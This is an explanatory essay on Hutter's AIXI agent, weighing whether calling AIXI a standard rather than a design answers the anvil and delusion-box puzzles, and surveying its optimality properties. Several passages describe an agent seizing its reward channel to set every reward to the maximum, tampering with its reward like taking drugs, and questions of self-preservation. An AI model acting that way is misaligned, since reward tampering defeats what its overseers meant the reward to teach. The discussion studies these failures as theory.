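# AIXI as a standard of ideal behaviour and not a design: whether this answers the anvil and delusion-box puzzles

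## What AIXI is and the two puzzles raised against it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in a world it does not know, assuming only that a computer program could generate that world. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and published a book on it in 2005. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best plan for an agent that already knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, supplies those likelihoods when the agent does not know them. It takes into account every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

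Critics have argued for some twenty years that an agent like AIXI would act foolishly in the physical world, such as by dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it, or by setting its own reward signal to the maximum and ignoring everything else. Defenders reply that AIXI specifies ideal behaviour and is not a design for a machine. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on exactly what the agent chooses, what it receives in response, and which worlds it counts as possible.

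### Actions and percepts

The agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a number $r_t$, the reward. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from all past actions and percepts. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward.

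This is an unusually general form of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Most of that field assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, as Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised. AIXI's environments have no such restriction. An action at step 3 may take effect at step 3,000, and an environment may contain traps that the agent can never escape.

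### The universal mixture

An agent that knew the true environment would only have to calculate. AIXI does not know it, and so spreads its belief over a hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives some prior probability. Hutter made this class enormous. It contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, which takes in every environment that a program can simulate, with or without chance events. Each environment $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) receives a positive weight $w_\nu$, larger for shorter programs, and the weights add up to at most 1. The weighted sum of all these environments is the universal mixture, $\xi$ (xi):

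$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

If the agent performs the actions from step 1 to step $t$, the probability that the mixture gives to the percepts from those steps is the sum of the probabilities that the environments in the class $\mathcal{M}$ give to them, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

The double bar marks the actions as supplied from outside. An environment gives the probability of the percepts that would follow if the agent took given actions, but it assigns no probability to the actions themselves. It is therefore not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

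Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) traces the construction to two old maxims. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham that one should prefer the simplest. Simplicity here is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language. The definition therefore needs a fixed reference machine, a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). A different reference machine gives the hypotheses different weights, so strictly speaking AIXI is a family of agents, one for each machine.

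Two further details matter for the puzzles. First, the probabilities that an environment assigns to the next percepts may add up to less than 1, because a program may stop producing output. The missing amount is the probability that the stream of percepts ends. Second, Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically function well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter call this a rather weak assumption in AIXI's case, since the class is so large.

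### The formula

In its simplest version, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps that has now reached step $k$, Hutter writes AIXI in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\bigl[r_k+\dots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program and $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the program's weight, and every extra bit halves it. $U$ is the reference machine. The condition under the last sum restricts it to programs that, when run on $U$ with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that fit one complete history of actions, observations and rewards, past and future. The square bracket holds the total reward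 the agent would collect in that history from now to the end.

Sums and maximizations alternate to the left of the bracket. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible percepts at one step, and each $\max$ picks the best action at one step. They alternate because the agent chooses each later action after seeing the earlier percepts. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, except that it evaluates each move by the opponent's most damaging reply, where AIXI takes an average. The outermost operator is an $\arg\max$, which returns the best action rather than its expected reward.

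The programs in this version are deterministic, but they also cover noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. Leike and Hutter express the same idea using the mixture $\xi$, defining AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward when $\xi$ supplies the probabilities. They also allow an infinite future and discount distant rewards.

As a simplified example, suppose the class contained only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, and the agent had two actions, A and B.

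| | Program length | Weight | Normalized weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Second environment | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The two weights add up to 5/32, and dividing each by that total gives 0.8 and 0.2. With one step left, the agent expects a reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 from action A and 0.2 from action B, so it chooses A. Suppose the reward is then 0. The first environment's program would have printed 1, so it no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum. The second environment's normalized weight rises from 0.2 to 1, and if the agent had another step, it would choose B and expect a reward of 1.

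When the agent has two steps, the alternation of sums and maximizations starts to matter. The first reward reveals the true environment whichever action the agent takes, so the agent is certain to get 1 on the second step. Starting with A is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and starting with B is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent again starts with A.

All of AIXI's learning works this way. A program drops out of the sum only when its output conflicts with the percepts received, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The agent's choice of A isn't evidence for either environment, because both programs take the action as input. Unlike in the toy example, a surprise never leaves just one program in the real class. Infinitely many programs fit everything seen so far but differ about what comes next, and the agent can rank them only by length.

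### Why no computer can run it

The last sum in the formula is a problem because evaluating it requires knowing which programs print the required percepts. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print the next percept one step later or may run forever without printing it, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. One can raise the estimate of the sum by running more programs for longer, but one never learns how far it is below the true value.

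Logicians rank such problems by how hard they are to compute. A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy and stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below but cannot tell how close it has come. It is limit computable if a program can keep revising its guess, up or down, so that the guesses eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when they have settled. An ordinary computer cannot even approximate a quantity above that level. AIXI's environments and the universal mixture are lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI in its original form, with an infinite discounted future, lies above the limit computable level for at least some reference machines. They then changed how the definition assigns value to a policy and let the agent choose an action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. This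 version is limit computable but still not computable.

Each of the two changes removes a separate obstacle. One is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and although it does not matter which the agent takes, a limit computation cannot always establish that they are tied. The margin $\varepsilon$ removes this obstacle. The other is that the original treatment of the infinite future conditioned on the agent's surviving forever. Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable in 2012, but the 2015 proofs establish this only for the version with the margin. Hutter had also defined a fully computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*.

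AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment in its own hypothesis class, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A world containing a machine that runs AIXI would have to produce AIXI's actions as part of its history. No environment in the class can do that, so AIXI gives such a world a prior probability of zero. The obstacle is choosing the best action rather than making predictions, since the mixture $\xi$ is itself a member of the class. The assumption that the class contains the true environment therefore fails for every world in which AIXI physically exists, even though it looks undemanding in other settings.

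### The Cartesian boundary

The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that agent and world affect each other only through actions and percepts. Writers on AIXI name it after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are two distinct substances that act on each other. Hutter's formula depends on this assumption in two places. The first is the expression $U(q, a_1..a_m)$, where the program $q$ receives the actions as input and nothing inside the program produces them. The second is the chain of maximizations, which takes the best available action at every future step up to $m$. No percept changes this, even one that reveals damage to a computer.

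Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe AIXI as a dualist whose policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". They mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. AIXI can still consider many disasters. Some programs in the class give a reward of 0 forever after a certain action, and others ignore everything the agent does from some moment on. But the formalism cannot express an event in the world that changes how the agent chooses. Such events are ordinary for an embedded agent, which is a physical part of the world it reasons about. For example, a person can get drunk and a computer can overheat.

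The boundary becomes awkward when we imagine AIXI in a body, as Hutter himself did. He asked readers to picture ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with an AIXI brain. Cameras and microphones would supply the observations, the actions would drive the motors and a loudspeaker, and the reward would combine the battery level and the condition of the body parts with signals from a teacher. He wrote that without a teacher at the beginning, the robot would run out of battery. His open questions about the robot include whether it would take drugs, whether it would commit suicide, and whether self-preservation can be learned or has to be innate.

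### The two puzzles

Hutter, who is at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, has developed the theory with students and co-authors, among them Jan Leike and Cole Wyeth. The best-known critics come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised the objections first. Rob Bensinger set them out at length, and Nate Soares, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant made the reasoning of embedded agents a research subject of its own. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the dispute as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", a fictional defender of AIXI. Bensinger argues that Solomonoff's theory cannot serve as a foundation for artificial intelligence, "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian".

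The two groups have ties to each other. Leike thanks MIRI in his thesis for enabling him to run research workshops, and Wyeth and Hutter set out in their paper to prove some of the failures that critics had until then mostly asserted. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau do not fit neatly into either group. In their 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they worked within Hutter's framework, with agents modelled closely on AIXI, and arrived at one of the two puzzles.

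The anvil problem comes from a blog comment by Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Anvil Problem*. He wrote that AIXI and AIXI*tl* would sooner or later "drop an anvil" on their own heads out of curiosity about the result, because neither can conceive of an outside event that changes the computation by which it chooses. In AIXI's formula, every hypothesis takes the agent's actions as given, and every plan assumes that the agent will keep maximizing expected reward until the last step. A falling anvil therefore enters the calculation only as a possible cause of percepts. If a hypothesis that fits the history so far predicts a good reward for dropping the anvil, the agent has a reason to try it. The argument thus combines a premise about what AIXI can represent with a prediction about what it will do. Bensinger wrote in a comment under his essay that his own version of the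 criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

The delusion box concerns the reward. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control the channel through which its reward arrives, and would then stop doing whatever its users meant the reward to teach. Ring and Orseau formalized the idea. They divided the environment into an inner environment, representing the world itself, and a box through which all its output must pass before reaching the agent. Each action combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a short program for the box to run on the next percept. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. But the reward is part of the percept, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward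 with 1, the maximum, whatever happens in the inner environment. Ring and Orseau concluded that a reward-maximizing agent, of which AIXI is a special case, will do this once it thinks the box is likely enough to exist. They presented this as a "statement" with a supporting "argument", a looser standard than theorem and proof, and meant the box to stand for any real shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out the reward. The agent correctly predicts that the box will give it the maximum reward, so its behaviour doesn't result from an error about the world.

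## The defence stated: a standard is not a design

One reply to both puzzles is that nobody proposed to build AIXI. A standard specifies the best behaviour, and people can judge agents against it even if no agent can meet it. A design is a specification that someone intends to implement, exactly or approximately. The defence holds that AIXI is a standard, a definition with no computer for an anvil to crush, and that the critics are therefore attacking a proposal Hutter never made.

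Whether he made it depends partly on what he and his colleagues wrote. They have used AIXI in at least four roles: as a definition of intelligence, as an upper bound on how well any agent can do, as a target for practical programs to approximate, and as a design for a machine. An objection that rules out AIXI in one role may not matter in another.

### The four roles

Hutter (2003) made the case for AIXI as a definition in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by considering a computer with no limits on time or memory. Perfect chess would be trivial for it because it could examine every possible game, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not be, because nobody has stated those problems precisely enough for a computer to solve them. He offered AIXI as "a suggestion for such a mathematical definition of AI".

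Shane Legg took this further in his 2008 doctoral thesis. According to Hutter, Legg supplied the philosophical background and studied a formal measure of intelligence built on the same theory. The measure expresses how well an agent performs across a wide range of environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score, so Hutter argued that one could call it the most intelligent agent.

A definition can be good even if nobody can build the thing it defines. Mathematicians define the shortest program that prints a given file, although no procedure can always find it. A definition fails when it misclassifies a case, even a hypothetical one. Defining knowledge as true belief, for example, wrongly counts a lucky guess as knowledge, whether or not anyone ever made that guess. Likewise, AIXI would be a poor definition of ideal intelligence if it did something plainly foolish. The anvil problem is awkward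 for this defence because surviving in nature was one of the problems that Hutter wanted a definition to make precise.

AIXI is an upper bound on how well an agent could do. In *Marcus Hutter*, an early 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter said that AIXI is the most intelligent agent anybody could "build", with the word in quotation marks because AIXI is purely mathematical and needs infinite computing power. He also said that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, gives developers no guidance, whereas with a formal definition they might even prove how close a system comes to the ideal.

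Suppose an ordinary robot steps away from falling anvils and collects more reward over its life than it would with AIXI in control. AIXI would then not be an upper bound on how well robots can perform. It could still be one for agents whose decision process cannot be affected by anything in their world.

A target for approximation must also lead programmers somewhere useful. Minimax, the rule for perfect play in games such as chess, is such a target. Under minimax, you choose the move that leaves you best off if your opponent always finds the strongest reply. No computer can follow minimax from the first move of a chess game to the last, so chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the rest. On his web page for the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter compares AIXI to minimax in this way. He says that AIXI has to be approximated in practice and that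 other general-purpose programs should aim at it.

An exact AIXI is impossible, but that doesn't settle whether AIXI is a good standard. An approximation that behaved badly because it resembled AIXI would count against the standard, and an anvil can land on an approximation because it runs on a physical computer.

Finally, AIXI could be a blueprint, meaning instructions for building a machine. Hutter's 2003 article states most clearly that it can't be one, since AIXI's incomputability "makes an implementation impossible". Yet in the same article Hutter advises starting the agent's training with simple tasks and giving a positive reward to roughly the better half of its outputs. He is also discussing a machine that people will use when he explains why the agent has to learn from the environment's rewards while the environment has no such obligation. Humans will eventually be the environment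 the agent communicates with, he explains, and they will want to dictate what is right and wrong.

| Role | What AIXI would provide | What would count against it | Does it matter that nobody can build AIXI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The meaning of "ideally intelligent" | A case in which AIXI acts foolishly | No |
| Upper bound | A level of performance that no agent can exceed | An agent that does better in the same situation | No |
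| Target | A model for practical programs | Programs that act badly because they resemble AIXI | Only if useful approximations are impossible too |
| Blueprint | Instructions for a machine | Any serious failure of the machine | Yes |

A definition or an upper bound is a standard and a blueprint is a design, but a target is harder to classify. People who approximate AIXI measure their programs against it, which makes it a standard, but they also intend to implement it as far as they can, which makes it a design. So a defender who says AIXI is only a standard must either give up the advice to approximate it or defend that advice separately.

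### How the roles mix in the texts

Hutter and his co-authors most consistently describe AIXI as a "gold standard". The phrase appears in the 2012 survey, on the web page for the 2005 book, in the interview and in two more recent works. Hutter, Quarel and Catt call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in the abstract of their 2024 textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Wyeth and Hutter wrote in 2025 that Hutter had intended the original AIXI as a "formal gold standard" for artificial general intelligence.

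The phrase "gold standard" is ambiguous, so it is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. In medicine, a gold standard is the test that doctors trust most and use to check other tests, which need not work the same way. Hutter often means more than this. In both the survey and the web page, he adds in the same sentence that practical programs should aim for AIXI. The textbook's abstract likewise goes from the gold standard to algorithms that approximate it, which readers can implement.

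The 2012 survey mixes the roles of standard and design most freely. Hutter writes there that AIXI is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", which is about as close as he comes to stating the defence. But the survey's opening summary presents the first working approximations as a breakthrough, "finally muting earlier critique that UAI is only a theory". (UAI is universal artificial intelligence, his name for the whole theory.) If AIXI were purely a standard, it would not need defending against the charge of being only a theory. The summary also reports that AIXI can learn to play tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man from scratch, but a far simpler program learned these games. That program approximates AIXI, using a data-compression method to predict and random sampling to plan. Hutter gives the program's own name later in the survey, but in the summary he calls it AIXI.

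Hutter also imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. No computer could run such a brain, so the passage can be read as a thought experiment. But Hutter says that researchers must investigate some of his questions about the robot "before risking this experiment", and he gives provisional answers to several of them. The robot would listen to a teacher. It would probably improve itself, since this would bring more reward. It would probably not take drugs, by which he means tampering with its own reward, because an early death would reduce its reward in the long run. With his falling anvil, Yudkowsky likewise imagines the formula in charge of a physical machine and asks what the machine would do.

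The interview contains similar shifts. In one answer Hutter calls AIXI "completely useless from a practical point of view", although he thinks researchers can borrow parts of it, for instance by using an ordinary data compressor in place of the search for short programs. In another he imagines building a household robot on the AIXI model. Its owner would reward it for washing the dishes well and punish it for doing it badly. He expected this to work reasonably well as long as the robot stayed below human level, and to become critical after that.

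Not everyone in the group writes this way. Leike's 2016 thesis sets aside practical algorithms and addresses fundamental questions, such as when an agent counts as optimal. The most telling text is by Wyeth and Hutter, who call AIXI a Cartesian dualist immediately after describing it as a gold standard. They add that it would presumably be important for an artificial general intelligence to be aware that it exists within its environment and that its computations obey the laws of physics. Someone who thought the anvil problem rested on a misunderstanding would have no reason to write this. Hutter, at least by 2025, regarded AIXI's dualism as a real limitation that deserved mathematical work.

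In 2003 and again in 2012, Hutter described AIXI as an agent "embedded in" an unknown environment. He meant only that the agent exchanges actions and percepts with the environment, though the phrase is easy to misread as saying that AIXI is an embedded agent in MIRI's sense.

### The defence in premises

Neither Hutter nor his co-authors seem to have set the defence out as an argument. They do not call the puzzles a strawman, and the nearest they come to saying that AIXI was never meant for building is to say that it cannot be built. The defence is therefore a reconstruction from scattered remarks. A fair version goes as follows:

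1. AIXI specifies which behaviour is best for an agent in an unknown computable world.
2. A specification of the best behaviour can be correct even if nothing physical can meet it.
3. The anvil problem and the delusion box are about a physical AIXI.
4. So neither puzzle counts against AIXI.

The most secure part of the argument is that a specification can be correct even if nothing can meet it. Minimax is the right account of perfect chess even though no one can play that way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hutter extends the point to science, saying that physicists and biologists do not reject a theory because its consequences take too long to compute. He agrees that a definition of intelligence that accounted for limited computing power would be even more useful than his own, but says that nobody has found a halfway satisfactory one.

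MIRI's researchers can accept all of this. Bensinger said that his complaint was not about uncomputability. AIXI ignores limits on computing power, and it also ignores the fact that the agent doing the computing is part of the world. The comparison with chess supports only the first idealization. A chess player is not a piece on the board, and no move can damage the player's brain, so minimax does not need the second. Critics who say that AIXI idealizes away the real problem accept that a standard may be unattainable, but they deny that this justifies leaving the agent out of its own world.

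Hutter comes close to this issue when he says in the interview that AIXI needs infinite time to produce a single action, and meanwhile "the world continues whether you want it or not". His claim that AIXI is optimal assumes an oracle that somehow delivers the answer within about a tenth of a second. Without the oracle, the agent's surroundings change while it computes. This suggests that the two idealizations are harder to separate for a physical agent than for someone analysing chess on paper.

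He was less accommodating when asked whether a general intelligence would need a body. He answered that a physical robot is unnecessary and probably a distraction, and that insisting on one confuses the body with the mind. But the anvil problem requires only a computer that something in the world can damage, so it applies even to a program that proves theorems and doesn't need a robot body.

The claim that AIXI specifies the best behaviour faces several challenges. First, the weights depend on the reference machine, so anyone who regards the choice of machine as arbitrary can ask why behaviour that is best by one machine's weights should be best in any deeper sense. Second, the behaviour that earns the most reward might not be the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage, and the delusion box puzzle depends on this difference. Third, MIRI's researchers can object that AIXI specifies the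 best behaviour only for an agent outside the world, and so not for agents like us.

The claim that the puzzles are about a physical AIXI is true of the anvil problem in its usual form, since an anvil needs hardware to fall on. But Yudkowsky also aimed his remark at AIXI*tl*, a computable variant that limits program length and running time. Hutter estimates its computation time for each action at roughly $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of up to 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, the factor $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$. Nobody will ever run AIXI*tl* at any useful size, but only because it needs too much computation. A physical AIXI*tl* involves no contradiction, so a defender can't dismiss it as easily as a physical AIXI.

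For the delusion box, the claim is doubtful. Ring and Orseau placed the box in the environment, and the agent's computer plays no part in their formal argument. Even if AIXI is only a definition, with nothing physical about it, one can still ask what it would do if its environment contained such a box. Someone who raises this puzzle can therefore agree that AIXI is only a standard and still object to the behaviour it defines as ideal.

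The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if both puzzles concerned a physical AIXI, and such a thing were impossible, they might still expose a fault in AIXI as a definition, because philosophers routinely test definitions on imaginary cases. A defender can answer that this imaginary case is a poor test, because AIXI assigns no prior probability to a world that contains AIXI, so it is unclear what it would mean for AIXI to be right or wrong about its situation there. That answer is reasonable, but a critic may reply that a definition of ideal intelligence ought to cover intelligent things that exist in the world, since all known ones do.

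The conclusion is only that the puzzles don't refute AIXI, and someone who builds an approximation of AIXI may still have to address them. A critic can restate the anvil problem for a program that resembles AIXI, runs on an ordinary computer and shares the assumption that nothing can interfere with its decisions. The reply that nobody could build the ideal doesn't answer this version of the problem.

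### Two other replies

People who defend AIXI against the puzzles often make a different argument, that a real AIXI would behave sensibly anyway. It would learn from experience or from a teacher that some actions end badly, much as a child does, and so leave the anvil alone. Hutter makes this kind of reply when he predicts that the robot would avoid drugs. He treats a physical AIXI as a legitimate subject and forecasts its behaviour. Whether his forecast is right has no bearing on whether AIXI is a standard, and if AIXI is only a standard, its defenders don't need a forecast.

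Others reply that AIXI does have a fault, which a modest change would repair. Wyeth and Hutter discuss several such changes. One gives the agent and its environments access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, so that the agent can consider worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Another, Self-AIXI, makes the agent uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Such changes may succeed, but anyone who adopts one as a repair concedes the critics' main point, because if the ideal agent has to be able to represent itself, the standard is the repaired agent and the original AIXI was at best an early version of it.

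The replies therefore don't combine into a stronger one. Someone who says that AIXI was never a design should be indifferent to how a physical AIXI would behave. Someone who expects a physical AIXI to avoid the anvil doesn't need a repair, at least for that puzzle. Someone who offers a repair can't also claim that the original already specifies the best behaviour for every agent.

In practice, people tend to give these replies together. In 2014 three AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's criticisms, and he published their comments without their names. One of them imagined AIXI running on a fantastic new chip inside a robot and set uncomputability aside as irrelevant. The specialist thereby conceded the point on which the defence rests, because the whole discussion was then about a physical AIXI. The specialist then argued that the robot would cope. It might not know in advance that an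 anvil is harmful, but the same is true of any learner, including humans. AIXI might well discover how to tamper with its reward, as people discover drugs, and its trainers would have to discourage this early, as parents do. The specialist also moved from predicting good behaviour to proposing a change to the agent, suggesting a "pessimistic" variant of AIXI that might be much easier to control.

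Another specialist praised Bensinger's dialogue as good philosophy, but thought its arguments would become interesting only when AIXI reached an intelligence far beyond the human level. Until then, they would matter as little to building intelligent machines as debates about consciousness. Talk of AIXI reaching a level of intelligence makes sense for a machine that engineers gradually improve, or perhaps for a new AIXI that still has everything to learn, but it makes little sense for a standard that a formula fixes. The specialist also expected an AIXI with a body to observe that body and model it well enough to consider modifying itself, while granting that it could never model itself perfectly.

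Only the remaining specialist described AIXI in the way the defence requires. This person doubted that approximating AIXI is the way to build a general intelligence, but saw AIXI, or something similar, as valuable as a theoretical benchmark. The specialist introduced the comment as unrelated to Bensinger's article, so it was not an answer to the puzzles. It was mainly about a different weakness, which is that AIXI at some point stops exploring and so does badly in certain environments that change after a long quiet period. Other agents never stop exploring, and in such environments they eventually come closer on average to the best possible behaviour. This is a reason to doubt that AIXI specifies the best behaviour in every sense of "best".

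## In what sense AIXI is optimal

The defence works only if AIXI specifies the best behaviour for an agent in an unknown computable world. Researchers have defined "best" in several precise ways, and AIXI does not satisfy all of them. Every definition uses the value $V_\nu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$. This is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ in $\nu$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

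No policy can have the highest possible value in every environment. Leike illustrates this with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action α brings a reward of 1 forever and action β a reward of 0 forever, while in the other the rewards are swapped. Whatever an agent does first is the worst choice in one of the two. Optimality for an agent that doesn't know its environment therefore has to be defined as something weaker, and definitions differ on what that is.

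| Notion | A policy satisfies it if | Does AIXI? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimality | after every history, no other policy has a higher expected reward under the prior | Yes, by definition |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | its gains over any rival, weighted by the prior, at least make up for its losses | Yes |
| Maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence | no other policy has a higher average value across all environments, weighted by the prior | Yes, if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine |
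| Pareto optimality | no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Yes, but so does every policy |
| Asymptotic optimality | in every environment, its value gets ever closer to the best value still attainable | No |

### One property with three names

AIXI is Bayes-optimal because Hutter defined it as the policy with the highest value in the universal mixture. Recent work such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) keeps this definition. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, and this sum is also the policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

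$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)\;=\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi\;=\;V_\xi^\pi$$

So the policy that does best in the mixture must also get the highest intelligence score. The test for balanced Pareto optimality takes the difference between two policies' values in each environment, multiplies it by the environment's weight and adds up the results. This is a rearrangement of the same sum, so AIXI's first three optimality properties are equivalent.

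In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, write that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior, although AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment.

Hutter considered in his 2003 article whether to call AIXI "optimal by construction". On that view, a theorem that compares AIXI with an agent who knows the true environment only measures how much harder it is to act without that knowledge, and does not prove that AIXI is optimal. But the same construction gives an optimal policy for any prior, even a bizarre one, so Bayes optimality is a reason to adopt a policy only for someone who already accepts the prior.

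### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality looks more promising because its definition doesn't use weights. It also seems a minimal demand, since a policy fails it only if another policy does better in some environment and no worse in any other. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets it, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, and his proof holds for any class of environments.

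But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This means that for any policy A, no policy B does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. If B does better than A somewhere, the two must choose different actions after some history. The class includes an environment that replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is A's and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A in this environment, so it doesn't do at least as well everywhere.

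For every policy, some environments reward it and punish its rivals. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". The program for such an environment needs to store only a finite list of percepts and one action, so the class contains it even if the policy itself is not computable. Even an agent that presses the same button forever is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is no great merit in AIXI.

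### An action the agent never tries

A small example shows what Bayes optimality does and doesn't deliver. There are two possible environments and two actions, and action 1 is irreversible.

| | Weight | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.9 | Pays 0.5 for that step | Pays 0 from then on, whatever the agent does |
| Second environment | 0.1 | Pays 0.5 for that step | Pays 1 from then on, whatever the agent does |

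The agent earns 0.5 per step if it always takes action 0, but expects only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per step from action 1, so it takes action 0. Both environments predicted the reward of 0.5, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The agent therefore faces the same choice with the same numbers at every later step, and never tries action 1. If the second environment is the true one, the agent earns half of what it could have earned, forever, and never gets any evidence of this.

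Peter Sunehag and Hutter noted in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that Bayesian agents can miss the best behaviour even when the class is finite and the environments are deterministic and each has positive weight. So the problem does not come from the size of AIXI's class.

AIXI does explore when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by getting it. Suppose that action 1 were reversible and gave its reward of 0 or 1 only for the step on which the agent took it. A single trial would then lose at most 0.5 in reward and would reveal the true environment. With $m$ steps left and no discounting, trying action 1 once and then acting on the result has an expected total reward of $0.9 \times 0.5(m - 1) + 0.1m$. Never trying it gives $0.5m$. The trial is better when more than nine steps remain. In the original example, the agent doesn't try action 1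 because it could not recover from a bad result.

The outcome also depends on the reference machine. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a difference of about three bits in program length. On another machine, the second environment's program might be one bit shorter than the first's, making the weights 1/3 and 2/3. The agent would then expect a reward of 2/3 per step from action 1 and take it immediately, which would ruin it in the first environment.

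### Learning to act well in the long run

Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the prior. Whichever environment $\mu$ in the class is the true one, the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value must shrink to nothing:

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $V_\mu^*$ is the value of the best policy for someone who knows $\mu$. The strong version requires the gap to vanish with probability 1, while the weak version requires only that its average over time vanish, so occasional lapses don't matter.

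Hutter conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal in the weak sense, as he and Tor Lattimore recall in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Laurent Orseau, who also worked on the delusion box, proved in 2010 that it isn't. In Leike's version of the proof, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other begins a long stretch without reward. A Bayesian agent tries the second action a number of times and then never takes it again. Another environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the second action is better. The agent never finds this out, so its value stays 1/2 below the best. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

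In some easier classes of environments, Bayes-optimal agents like AIXI do learn to act optimally. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy can approach the best average value in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal policy does so too. This result covers environments with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided the agent becomes more far-sighted over time. It does not cover the class of all computable environments, because that class contains traps.

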